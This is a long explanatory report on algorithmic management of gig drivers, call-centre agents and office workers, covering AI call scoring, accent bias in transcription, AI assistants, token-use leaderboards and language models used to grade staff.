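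Uber disputes Sherman's numbers and says it kept an average of 21 per cent of fares in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter for drivers. Much of the disagreement is about costs, because Uber subtracts insurance and other fees before calculating its share. Sherman compared 100 nearly identical trips by one driver and found that the costs Uber reported ranged from $13.75 to $50. These costs increased with the passenger's fare and fell as the driver's pay rose, but the day and hour of the trip made no significant difference. This is a good reason to question the 21 per cent, but trips by one driver on one road aren't enough to produce a better figure. Uber could settle the argument about whether it tailors pay to individual drivers by publishing what it offered different drivers for the same trip at the same moment.

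### What drivers and passengers gain

Drivers value choosing their own hours. Keith Chen, who had led economic research at Uber, and three colleagues analysed the hours of nearly 200,000 drivers in *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019). They used the times each driver chose to work to estimate the lowest pay he would accept at different times of the week. The gap between that minimum and his actual pay was more than twice what it would have been under a less flexible schedule. The data come from 2015 and 2016, before Uber priced each trip individually. A company that learned each driver's minimum could cut his pay to that level, so the benefit may be smaller now.

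Software matching also saves time. Kala found that the new system shortened drivers' waits between trips and lowered passengers' fares. When cars are scarce, always sending the nearest one makes some drivers travel far to reach a passenger, which leaves even fewer cars free. Juan Camilo Castillo, Dan Knoepfle and Glen Weyl call this a "wild goose chase", and they found that dynamic pricing and better dispatching reduce it. Knoepfle works for Uber, but readers don't have to trust the company to accept the mechanism.

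Monitoring also appears to protect passengers. In *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (2021), Meng Liu, Erik Brynjolfsson and Jason Dowlatabadi matched New York taxi trips with Uber trips between the same places at the same time. On metered airport routes, taxi drivers drove about 8 per cent further than Uber drivers, and passengers from out of town got even longer detours. On airport trips with a flat fare, where a detour earned the driver nothing, the difference disappeared. This suggests that the taxi drivers were padding the fare, and that tracking, ratings and easy complaints kept Uber's drivers from doing the same. Now that Uber quotes a price in advance, its drivers have less to gain from a detour.

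### Workarounds and the companies' answers

The simplest way for drivers to push back is to decline bad offers. Uber says they may do this without penalty and that they decline or ignore a significant share of requests. It also lets them keep rival apps open and take whichever offer suits them. Some drivers doubt that declining carries no penalty. One told the Oxford researchers that after he turned down two jobs and no more came, he wondered whether the system was ignoring him and felt he had better accept the next one.

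Some drivers log off together to raise fares. If enough of them do so in one area, the software detects a shortage and raises the price, and they log back on to collect it. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020) compares Uber's price estimates with the number of passengers leaving planes at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, to show how dynamic pricing rewards drivers for withholding their cars. Couriers also share or rent accounts and fake their locations, and some have colluded with restaurants over invented orders.

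According to *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, Lindsey Cameron's 2024 study of ride-hailing drivers found that both those who follow the app's nudges and those who feed it false data come to feel skilled and in control, which keeps them working towards the company's goals. Burawoy had reached much the same conclusion about machine operators.

For *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (2026), Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues held 37 interviews between July 2023 and April 2024 with 17 current or former managers from ten food and grocery delivery companies. The managers said they often discovered workers' tricks by luck, a week or two late, when something in the data looked odd. In the early years, when growth mattered most, one company knew about a lot of fraud and did little about it. Later the companies set up specialist teams.

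Companies usually responded to couriers' tricks with new rules. One company found that couriers were rejecting orders to push up the fee, so it capped fees at £45 and, if nobody accepted an order within 15 minutes, told the customer that no rider was available. Couriers had also marked meals as delivered when they were not. A two-digit code that the customer gives at the door cut this from about 2 per cent of orders to about 0.2 per cent. Companies also introduced face checks to stop account sharing and updated their apps to stop couriers faking their locations. A courier who kept breaking the rules got a notice, then a warning, then a temporary block and finally a permanent one.

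Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that workers unwittingly test and debug the system for free, and that one person's trick can bring tighter control for everyone. Strikes seemed to work better than such tricks. They cost companies little money. One manager put the loss from a strike before Valentine's Day at about 13,000 and called it peanuts. But strikes made companies worry about their reputation with investors and sometimes led to talks.

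The managers' examples support the first half of this conclusion. The second half, that workers end up worse off, is harder to support, because the companies would have had reason to stop customers paying for meals that never arrived, whoever found the loophole. A £45 cap also can't affect many takeaway deliveries. More importantly, managers could only describe the tricks they had noticed, so any that workers hid as well as Mathewson's pieceworkers hid their stocks would not appear in these interviews.

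### Surveys of control and wellbeing

*When Algorithms Manage Humans* (Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 464 ride-hailing, delivery and logistics workers in Indian cities. Workers who reported more supportive treatment, such as training, fair pay and clear feedback, reported higher wellbeing, however strictly the app controlled them. The link between support and performance was weaker under moderate control than under loose or strict control. The paper suggests that strict control works if the rules are clear and workers can appeal, but its questions mostly measured how strict the control was, not how clear the rules were.

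These are correlations from a single survey, although the paper uses a statistical method designed for causal questions. The workers rated their own performance and wellbeing as well as their platform, so a good mood could have raised all three scores. Workers who couldn't tolerate an app's control may also have quit before the survey.

Eurofound asked nearly 4,000 Europeans who do remote work through online platforms about sanctions. More than 40 per cent worked under a system of warnings, and between 20 and 27 per cent used platforms that suspend or dismiss people immediately for poor results. The survey left out drivers and couriers, and Eurofound did not report how the sanctions affected workers' wellbeing. Wang (2026) notes in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* that the survey used a convenience sample, so its percentages may not hold for all platform workers.

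### Accounts closed for fraud

In 2020, drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its international headquarters, for closing their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber had told one London driver that its systems had detected irregular trips linked to fraud, and another that he had used software to manipulate the app. According to their union, neither got further details or a chance to appeal.

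Uber told the court that software had only raised the suspicion, and that staff on a risk team had then examined each case. Two of them had to agree before the company closed an account. In March 2021 the district court accepted that people had made the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that its staff's role was much more than symbolic. The company had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and the drivers had no chance to give their side.

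This mattered because European data protection law gives people extra rights when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them, including the right to learn the logic behind it. The court ordered Uber to explain, but in October 2023 a court found that it still had not done so properly for two of the drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

None of these rulings settled whether the drivers had cheated. The accusation was hard to contest because, unlike Hendry, who knew which number he was disputing, the drivers didn't know which trips had seemed suspicious. Without knowing that, a driver can't show that he was where his phone said he was.

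In its 2026 report, Uber describes a fuller procedure for American drivers. It tells them why it has closed an account, and they can usually appeal in the app and send evidence. Uber says a support specialist reviews every appeal and makes the final decision. It doesn't say how much of the data behind the accusation the driver can see, or how often specialists reopen accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether specialists overrule the software. Privacy International, a campaign group, asks companies in *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* to publish what authority their reviewers have and how they were trained, which the Amsterdam judges could not find out. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, also provides for human review.

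## Call centres where AI scores every conversation

Call-centre work can't be measured only by counting, as Amazon counts scans and Uber counts trips, because somebody has to judge how well the worker dealt with the customer. Supervisors used to do this by listening to a few calls. Many employers now use software that transcribes every call, checks whether the worker kept to the script and estimates the mood of the conversation, which vendors call sentiment analysis. Workers' scores no longer depend on which calls a supervisor happened to hear, but the software can make the same mistake about the same person hundreds of times a month. Some call centres also use AI to suggest replies to workers, and two large field studies found that this helps beginners much more than the best workers.

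### From a few calls to all of them

In the call centres of the 1990s, software already routed calls, set the pace and recorded conversations, but people judged the quality of the work. Evaluators typically review less than 5 per cent of calls by hand, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026). Evaluators fill in a scorecard with questions such as whether the agent (the worker who takes the call) greeted the customer or acknowledged their concern.

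A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, can answer the same questions from a transcript. It answers each one yes or no, with a confidence score from 0 to 100, and drafts coaching notes on what the agent did well and what they should improve.

Suppose an agent handles 80 per cent of her calls properly and gets a bonus if she scores at least 75 per cent. A supervisor who marks five calls a month will find at least four good ones about 74 per cent of the time, so she loses the bonus roughly one month in four through bad luck. Software that correctly marked all 1,000 of her calls that month would put her close to 80 per cent and give her the bonus every month.

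Now suppose the software mistranscribes her speech because of her accent and fails one in ten of the calls she handled well. Her score drops to about 72, and she will almost never get the bonus. Scoring more calls doesn't help, because the mistakes all lower her score. A colleague who works no better, but whose speech the software transcribes correctly, gets the bonus every month.

A complete record also makes it easier to discipline people. If an agent makes a serious slip in one call in a hundred, a supervisor who samples five calls a month has about a 5 per cent chance of hearing one that month. Software that checks all 1,000 of the month's calls will find about ten. In an interview with the DeGroote School of Business in Canada, a speaker on call centres pointed out that even top performers make mistakes, so an employer can produce such evidence against anyone. Arbitrators who review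 it often don't see that the employer singled the worker out.

### Pay and appeals in British call centres

In *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) report on their November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers in British telecoms and finance call centres, and on their interviews with union representatives across eight call centres. In the two sectors, 81.3 per cent of agents faced constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis. The share of agents whose scores depend on sentiment may be lower.

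According to the union representatives, sentiment scores can change an agent's performance-related pay by up to 40 per cent, which would be £120 on a monthly bonus of £300. The typical effect may be much smaller.

Some workers saw their scores drop without explanation after the software arrived. Managers and the outside developers typically told them that it analysed only the technical content of a call. Many of the representatives doubted this and thought it might also judge tone, react to accents and put neurodiverse workers at a disadvantage. Scores may also have dropped because supervisors had previously marked generously or picked the better calls. But the workers couldn't see the criteria, so they couldn't tell whether the software was stricter or faulty, and did not know what to change.

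In some of the call centres, agents can ask a manager to review a call that the software scored badly, while in others a review is hard to get. Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge a score and managers could correct it. Employers that allow appeals may well treat their staff better in other ways too, so the appeals may not explain the whole difference.

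Still, call-centre agents have an advantage over Uber drivers when they appeal, because their calls are recorded. Many managers had a limited understanding of how the scoring worked, but a manager can listen to a call and decide that the agent was polite without knowing why the software scored the agent as impolite.

Workers also need to know that they can object. In a 2024 Communication Workers Union survey of its telecoms and finance members, 79.3 per cent were unaware of new technology at work and of their ability to challenge it, according to the union's *T&FS* page. About 95 per cent had never tried to find out how a particular technology worked. In Pannini and Benassi's study, employers often consulted union representatives only after deciding to adopt the software, when little was left to negotiate about pay or discipline.

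Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026), in *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, also found that much depended on managers. In 2022 and early 2023 they interviewed 34 call-centre workers at BT and the outsourcing company Teleperformance, in Britain and Greece. One BT worker said managers kept changing which statistics they monitored, and another said it came down to management styles. A lenient manager could ignore a low figure that a hostile one might go looking for. The researchers recruited some of the workers through unions, so the sample may include more critics than a random one would.

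One BT worker described an older colleague who listened to the customer before starting on the work. He took too long by the statistics, and the company eventually managed him out. This is one workmate's account, but the method is a good one. In the field study of an AI assistant described below, the best agents also asked more questions at the start, to avoid spending time on the wrong problem.

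### How a recording becomes a score

The first step is speech recognition. Engineers measure its accuracy by the word error rate, the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If an agent says "I can refund that today" and the transcript has "can't" instead of "can", the error rate is 20 per cent and the meaning is reversed. The rate would be the same if the program got only "that" wrong, which would do no harm.

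Researchers at the bank NatWest tested how accurately speech-to-text programs transcribe British accents (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, *Mind the Accent Gap*, 2026). They recorded 90 people reading out questions about their spending, then added noise or lowered the sound quality. The average error rate was 6 per cent for clean recordings, 12.9 per cent at telephone quality and 20 per cent when other people were talking in the background. One question about spending at Tesco was transcribed as "Hi Monte Santesco last year".

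The effect of accent depended on the system. When one program processed speech in one-second pieces, as a live assistant might, it made errors in 22.2 per cent of words from Scottish speakers and about 13 per cent from everyone else. When it had the whole recording, its error rate for Scottish speakers was 11.4 per cent, about the same as for the others. Another program did worse on southern English speech than on Scottish. Extra training on British financial recordings reduced the gap between the best and worst accent groups in one model from 2.3 percentage points to 1.5.

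These were short questions from customers to a voice assistant, and call-centre calls are longer and less tidy. Errors in transcribing the customer can hurt the agent too. If a complaint is garbled in the transcript, the software may not register that the agent answered it.

American tests show similarly mixed results. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compares four commercial speech-recognition programs on speech from the Pacific Northwest. Their average error rate was 15 per cent for white speakers, 20 per cent for African American speakers and 23 per cent for Chicano speakers. Amazon's highest error rate for any group was lower than IBM's lowest. IBM's program had no gap between white and African American speakers, but its error rate for Chicano speakers was much higher (35 per cent against 21). An employer therefore can't assume that a program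 with a low average error rate, or a small gap between two groups, will be equally accurate for all staff.

Judging mood is harder. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, from the voice software company Hume AI, give the example of "I'm fine", which can be reassuring, irritated, sarcastic or distressed depending on how someone says it. Software that reads only the transcript misses the difference. Software that also analyses the sound has to recognise emotion in voices, and the models they tested did so unevenly. (The distinction matters in law as well, because the EU's AI Act restricts employers from inferring emotions from workers' voices.)

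*CO-VADA* (2025) summarises earlier research in which emotion recognition worked better on women's voices than on men's, and speech recognition made more mistakes with elderly speakers. Speech systems also did significantly worse with people who have speech disorders. That is the closest this evidence comes to the union representatives' worry about neurodiverse workers.

Even an accurate reading of a conversation's mood may be a poor measure of the agent's performance. Customers who ring about a wrong bill are angry before anyone answers, so an agent who gets more of those calls will have more negative conversations however well she handles them.

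In the last step, a model reads the transcript and scores the agent. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested 18 language models on 3,000 real transcripts. They changed details that should not affect the score, such as the agent's name or how formally the agent spoke, and used another model to check that the meaning had stayed the same. Depending on the model, between 5.4 and 13 per cent of the yes-or-no answers flipped. Changing only the name to suggest a different ethnicity flipped about 6 per cent on average, and adding cultural expressions as well flipped nearly 10 per cent. If each answer on a ten-question scorecard has an independent 6 per cent chance of flipping, 46 per cent of calls would have at least one answer flip.

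The flip rate counts changes in both directions, so it does not show that any group gets lower marks. Some flips may also be random, since a language model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Employers most need to look for a consistent bias against one accent or style, because random flips would largely cancel out over 1,000 calls and a consistent bias would not.

Showing the models an agent's past scores had the largest effect, reversing up to 16.4 per cent of answers. If a poor record makes a poor mark more likely, an agent who starts badly will find it hard to recover. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly, but an employer can avoid this problem by not giving the software the old scores.

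### What vendors and employers check

An obvious way for a vendor to test the software is to compare its marks with those of human evaluators, but high agreement can be misleading. If the humans answer yes to 90 per cent of the questions, a program that always answers yes will agree with them 90 per cent of the time. The overall figure also doesn't show how often the software wrongly fails a good call, or whether that happens more to some groups of workers than to others, and an employer would need to know both.

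Cisco, which sells call-scoring software, describes another check in Webex's *The Quality Intelligence Revolution*. When a supervisor overrides a score, the correction is used to retrain the model, bringing it closer to the standards of the company using it. This should reduce errors that supervisors notice. But they can only correct the calls they look at, and if agents don't know they can appeal, many undeserved low marks will never reach a supervisor. The model will also learn any prejudice the supervisors share.

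Human evaluators are also inconsistent and biased, so AI scoring should be compared with a supervisor who hears five calls and may dislike the agent. Observe.AI's staff found fault with language models that score calls, though they had no commercial reason to, which makes their results more credible. NatWest needed only 90 speakers to measure errors by accent among potential users of its assistant. A large employer could run the same test on its own agents before tying their pay to AI scores.

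### An assistant trained on the best agents

Employers can use the same recordings to score agents and to train a program on how the best ones work. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied such a program at a large American company that sells business software. Its agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small businesses by text chat. The program, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, learned from past chats, with extra weight on those of top performers. It suggested replies and links to technical documents, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

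The company introduced the assistant to different agents at different times, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, because only two people were giving the training and the budget was limited. This let the researchers compare changes in each agent's work with changes over the same months among agents who didn't have the tool. The data covered 3 million chats and 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom got the assistant. Managers chose who went first, which could have favoured stronger agents, but the results for speed were much the same when the researchers corrected for this.

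The agents had been resolving just under two problems an hour, and the assistant raised that by 15 per cent on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 per cent. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled fifth showed no significant gain in problems resolved per hour, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant's prompts distracted these agents, or that accepting an adequate reply was easier than writing a better one.

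A randomised trial at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba found a similar pattern. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, followed 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job for four weeks in early 2024. About half of them got an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. These agents identified problems 7.9 per cent faster and finished chats 1.1 per cent faster, and customers gave them slightly higher ratings. But the assistant didn't change what agents could offer customers, who came back about the same problem just as often.

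If Alibaba had judged its agents by the customers' mood alone, it would have recorded an improvement in service without solving any more problems.

The trial shows more clearly that the assistant can hurt the best agents' performance. Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths by their earlier ratings. Access to the assistant raised the ratings of the lowest fifth by 0.81 points on a five-point scale and lowered those of the top fifth by 0.28. The top fifth's customers also came back slightly more often. The researchers compared top agents who had the assistant with top agents who didn't, so the result can't be explained by the tendency of agents who do unusually well one month to do worse the next.

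Ni and colleagues think the assistant encouraged the top agents to switch to other customers' chats and leave the first customer waiting. These agents did spend longer away from the chat and reply more slowly, though some of the estimates are only weakly significant. All the agents in the trial were fairly new, so the "top" agents were the best of an inexperienced group.

### Who gains when software copies the expert

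Taylor's planning office collected what craftsmen knew, and Hoxie's team feared that the crafts would die out as a result. In the American study, beginners seem to have retained some of what they learned from the assistant. During outages, agents who had been using it still finished chats 15 to 25 per cent faster than before they had it. The improvement grew the longer they had used it, and agents who had mostly ignored its suggestions showed none. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the researchers could measure only the length of the chats, not whether agents solved the customer's problem. Still, this is evidence that workers who rely on such a tool can learn from it.

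Customers also wrote to the beginners more politely and asked for a manager almost a quarter less often. Fewer of the newer agents left, although the company may have given the tool first to people it expected to stay.

The employer probably gained more. The researchers roughly estimated that it could handle the same number of problems with 12 per cent fewer working hours. By industry estimates, replacing an agent in the United States costs between $10,000 and $20,000, and about 60 per cent leave each year. A company loses less when a good agent leaves if it can still pass on her methods.

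Top agents supplied much of the material and got little in return. Managers estimated that performance bonuses made up 20 to 40 per cent of an agent's take-home pay. They thought the assistant might have raised bonuses, but warned that companies commonly raise targets when too many agents meet them. This ratchet effect could also affect agents who had not sped up.

Suppose agents resolve two problems an hour on average, and the company pays a bonus to anyone who beats the average by 20 per cent, or 2.4 an hour. If the assistant raises the average by 15 per cent, the bonus threshold rises to 2.76. An expert who resolves 2.6 both before and after the change loses her bonus, partly because the software spread her methods to other agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so they could not check whether anything like this happened.

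One proposal is to pay agents for helping to train the model. The employer also has a reason to do this. Top agents followed the AI's suggestions more and more over time, and if they stop writing their own replies, there will be less material to train the next version. One manager said some call centres already had skilled agents reviewing the AI's suggestions and writing better ones.

Agents in both field studies could ignore the software's advice. But an employer that scores every call for keeping to the script can make the suggested words compulsory in practice, and neither study tested advice software and scoring software together. One BT worker told Dencik and colleagues that he knew nearly all the procedures but still had to follow the scripts, which made his calls longer while managers wanted them shorter.

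Workers elsewhere have reported that AI made their jobs worse. In late 2025, the research arm of a union federation surveyed 168 South Korean call-centre workers (summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). It found that 60.8 per cent thought conditions had deteriorated after AI came in, while 23.7 per cent had expected them to improve. The average number of customer complaints a day rose from 8.55 to 10.08. The sample is small and a union federation chose the questions. Still, the Korean and American results could both be right, because the effect may depend on the kind of AI. An assistant that only the agent sees can make her look more competent, whereas a customer who has just struggled with a faulty automated system may take it out on her.

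## Office workers ranked by their use of AI and graded by language models

Office work rarely leaves a record as clear as a call-centre recording, which a manager can replay if an agent disputes a score. An engineer's or marketing manager's work over six months is spread across documents, code, meetings and other people's projects, and employers have never had a good way to measure it. In 2025 and 2026, some employers instead counted how much each person used AI. Staff raised their counts by giving AI pointless tasks, and within months employers were closing AI-use leaderboards and capping use. Employers and managers have also begun to use language models to draft performance reviews or score staff. A model can read far more of someone's work than a manager can, but experiments have found that models score AI-written text too generously and that length and style affect their scores.

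### Leaderboards for tokens

The usual measure of AI use is the token, a short word or part of a longer one that a language model reads or writes. AI companies charge by the token, so an employer can usually get the figures from its billing records. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, and it often rereads earlier material at each step. The count includes this rereading, so someone who leaves several agents running can use far more tokens than a colleague who types questions all day.

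A Meta employee used company data to build a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models. According to a report in The Information quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, it covered more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250, who could earn titles such as "Token Legend". Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site, reports that the board recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. The person in first place used about 281 billion, which is 400 times the average and equal to 108,000 tokens a second. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost about $1.4 million, though Meta has not published what it paid, and AI companies usually charge much less for text that a model rereads. Neither Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, nor Andrew Bosworth,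 the chief technology officer, made the top 250. Bosworth had praised an engineer who spent as much on tokens as he earned. The board closed two days after the press reported on it.

Amazon's leaderboard, KiroRank, was named after the company's AI coding assistant and gave heavy users badges. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) quotes an employee who said that, after being criticised in a performance review for not using AI enough, they automated prompts unrelated to the job, which was "the most fun I've had at work". Others built agents with an in-house tool called MeshClaw and gave them unnecessary tasks, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May 2026, saying that employees had created it as a test version and that it had never been an approved tool.

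Most of the tricks that Amazon's warehouse workers use to improve their scan rates cost the company little, but every token costs money. An unnamed company spent $500 million on Claude in a month after failing to limit its employees' use, according to an Axios report cited by Osmonbekov (2026) in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Tokenminimizing* that Meta, Uber and AT&T had capped their employees' AI use by mid-June.

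A ranking encourages this waste more than a fixed target does, because there is always somebody to overtake. Amazon also has a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week. A developer can count towards that target with one pointless prompt, so the figure is easy to fake, but faking it wastes little.

### Did the count affect careers?

Meta told employees in 2025 to document their "AI-driven impact", and in 2026 made it a formal part of their evaluations, where it influences promotions and bonuses, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026). Managers are supposed to judge how effectively people use the company's AI tools, but a manager who has no good measure of effectiveness may well count tokens instead.

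Amazon said in June that it did not track AI use as a performance metric and monitored tokens only to understand costs. In October Terk Terkowitz, a senior Amazon engineer, wrote in a memo to its software engineers that token counts and similar measures were "deeply flawed", and that treating them as targets would raise costs. He also wrote that the measures had correlated well with the outputs that matter, and that engineers could reasonably use them, with care, in thinking about their careers. Tilo (2026) points out in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that Terkowitz did not address whether the measures enter formal reviews or promotion decisions.

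The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because good teams may take up new tools first. AI also makes it easy to produce more code changes, so their number will rise with token use whether or not the product improves. Shopify's chief executive has complained of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that colleagues then have to review. A correlation can also disappear once people know the number is being watched, a point the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975 that is now known as Goodhart's law. Terkowitz did tell managers to check whether the output of the heaviest tenth of users had risen to match their use, and to find out why the lightest tenth used AI so little.

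Terkowitz also told engineers that if AI does not help with their work, this is "a finding, not a failing", which they should document and take to their manager. The consultant Neely (2026) points out in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* that an engineer who reports this is likely to be one of the low users managers are watching. It may be safer to run the tool, ignore its output and say nothing, in which case Amazon learns less about where its tools fail. Mathewson's pieceworkers hid their better methods from the time-study man for much the same reason.

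The most serious claim about token counts is that a company used them to help decide whom to lay off. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. In July, 26 of them sued, the Associated Press reported (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue*). They allege that Meta used token dashboards, keystroke monitoring and software-assisted rankings to help choose people, and made no adjustment for medical or family leave. All 26 had taken protected leave.

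Ranking employees by total token use puts those who took leave at a disadvantage. An employee who uses 100 million tokens a month and takes three months' leave will have used 300 million after half a year, while a colleague who uses tokens at the same rate and takes no leave will have used 600 million. Dividing by the months worked removes the difference. The employees suing Meta would have to show that it ranked people by total use. According to *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, Meta says that people, not AI, made the decisions, and a federal court denied the employees' initial request for relief but left open the possibility of a preliminary injunction.

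### How software enters the review

Managers already use language models to write reviews. In a survey of 1,000 managers by the company Headway, 33 per cent had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review, according to TechRadar's *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?*. A similar survey a year earlier found 41 per cent, so the practice is common but not obviously growing. Some Meta employees have used Metamate, the company's AI assistant, for their self-assessments and for templates when reviewing colleagues. Several found that the drafts needed a lot of work because they lacked details of what each person had done, according to HRKatha, an Indian human-resources publication.

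The cybersecurity company Mimecast has gone further and built AI reporting into its review process. Tim Seamans, who is in charge of AI adoption there, described it to Stoller (2026), in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*. It works roughly as follows:

1. Mimecast makes AI a performance expectation, and about half of its employees have set themselves an AI goal for the year, such as earning a certificate or learning to build a team of agents.
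2. AI agents collect data on how much each employee uses AI and how efficiently that person uses tokens.
3. The agents send managers regular reports on each person and flag "champions" for managers to praise on team calls.
4. The manager writes the review. Someone who does not adopt what Seamans calls an "AI-native mindset" will tend towards a rating of under-delivering.
5. Bonuses depend partly on results for the whole company.

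Seamans says Mimecast rewards people for the value they create, not for how much they use AI or how much time it saves them. That is a sensible answer to KiroRank, and a company-wide result is much harder to fake than a token count. But one employee can hardly affect such a result, so it doesn't help a manager compare two people. The agents' reports do, but they contain the usage figures that Seamans says Mimecast does not reward.

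At Wonder, the food company run by Marc Lore, an AI algorithm determines who gets promoted, according to *‘It’s very objective’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), whose title is Lore's description of the system. The argument for such a system has some merit. If ten staff each produce 100 documents in six months, their manager would need 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, to read them all at ten minutes each, so no manager does it. Most judge from what they happened to see, which favors people who work near the manager or talk well in meetings. A language model can read all 1,000 documents, mark them against the same criteria, and quote a passage to support each mark, leaving the manager to check the marks.

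Some research supports the claim of consistency. Jebaratnam (2026), in *Why Accuracy Alone Is Not Enough*, summarises a review of nine studies published between 2019 and 2025, which found AI evaluation more consistent, more reliable and better at predicting performance. This did not make employees trust it more. They judged its fairness mainly by whether they could understand and question how it reached a result. Hill (2026), in *The rise of the bot boss*, reports that Jason Thatcher, who co-wrote a study in *MIS Quarterly*, likewise found that workers push back when employers give software authority over them. Workers could be mistaken about a system that is fairer than their boss, so it matters how well language models judge work.

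### Language models as judges

Researchers often use one language model to grade another's output because it is much cheaper than paying people, and they have closely studied the graders' errors. Most of the experiments below used models that are now old, and they tested the grading of answers, essays and job applications, not annual reviews.

Language models can grade an answer higher because it is longer. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), took answers that contained a list, had a model reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. Two of the three models they tested as judges preferred the longer answer 91 per cent of the time. GPT-4, the strongest of the three, did so 9 per cent of the time, which suggests that better models make this error less often. But GPT-4 still has some bias toward length. Yann Dubois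 and colleagues, in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), asked one model for either short or detailed answers, and its win rate with a GPT-4 judge rose from about 23 per cent for the short answers to 64 per cent for the detailed ones. Detail is often useful, so not all of that difference is bias, but an employee who writes a short, plain self-assessment has reason to worry that a model will mark it down for its length.

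Language models also favour text written by language models. Walter Laurito and colleagues, in *AI–AI Bias* (2025), gave models pairs of descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, one by a person and one by a model. The models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than human readers did. Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang simulated hiring for 24 occupations in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025). Applicants who wrote their CVs with the same model that did the screening were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Simple measures that made it harder for the model to recognise its own writing cut the bias by more than half.

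The research group Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that the models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch AI is a single employer, so the result may not hold for other kinds of work.

Rajarshi Haldar and Julia Hockenmaier also found in *Rating Roulette* (2025) that models often rated the same text differently from one run to the next. Averaging several runs reduces this variation but, as with call scoring, doesn't remove any consistent bias against a group. In *Examining the responsible use of zero-shot AI approaches to scoring essays* (2024), Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of the testing organisation ETS compared GPT-4o with human markers on about 13,000 school essays. GPT-4o gave nearly everyone lower marks, by almost a point on a six-point scale, and the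 gap was somewhat larger for Asian American students than for others.

### Managers are poor judges too

Managers, the alternative to flawed models, also rate employees poorly. Chockalingam Viswesvaran, Deniz Ones and Frank Schmidt pooled earlier studies in *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings* (1996) and found that two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlated at only 0.52, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. On the usual interpretation, about half of the variation in such ratings reflects performance and the rest is error. In a 2000 study of ratings of nearly 4,500 managers, Steven Scullen, Michael Mount and Maynard Goff attributed between 53 and 62 per cent of the variation to the rater's own peculiarities.

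Kevin Murphy and Richard DeShon objected in the same year that two supervisors may see different parts of a job, so some of their disagreement is information rather than error. They are probably right that 0.52 is too low. But nobody argues that managers' ratings are precise, and a language model could judge employees poorly and still do better than their managers. The studies above do not settle whether it does, because almost none compared a model and a manager on the same employees.

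Managers make different mistakes, so an employee with a hostile boss can move to another team. If the whole company uses one model to grade employees, she faces the same bias on every team, even if the model is as accurate as the managers.

### What a noisy score hides

Suppose that true performance and grading error vary equally, roughly as the 0.52 implies for human ratings. In a group of 256 employees, six of every 16 are average, four are 1 point better, four are 1 point worse, one is 2 points better and one is 2 points worse. Whatever their performance, the grader scores six of every 16 employees correctly, four 1 point too high, four 1 point too low, one 2 points too high and one 2 points too low.

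In this company, 28 people score exactly 2 points above average. They got there in three ways:

| True performance | Grader's error | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 points too many | 6 |
| 1 point above average | 1 point too many | 16 |
| 2 points above average | None | 6 |

On average, these 28 people are only 1 point better than their colleagues, and the rest of their score is luck. In general, the expected true advantage equals the score multiplied by the share of the variation that is real, which is half here.

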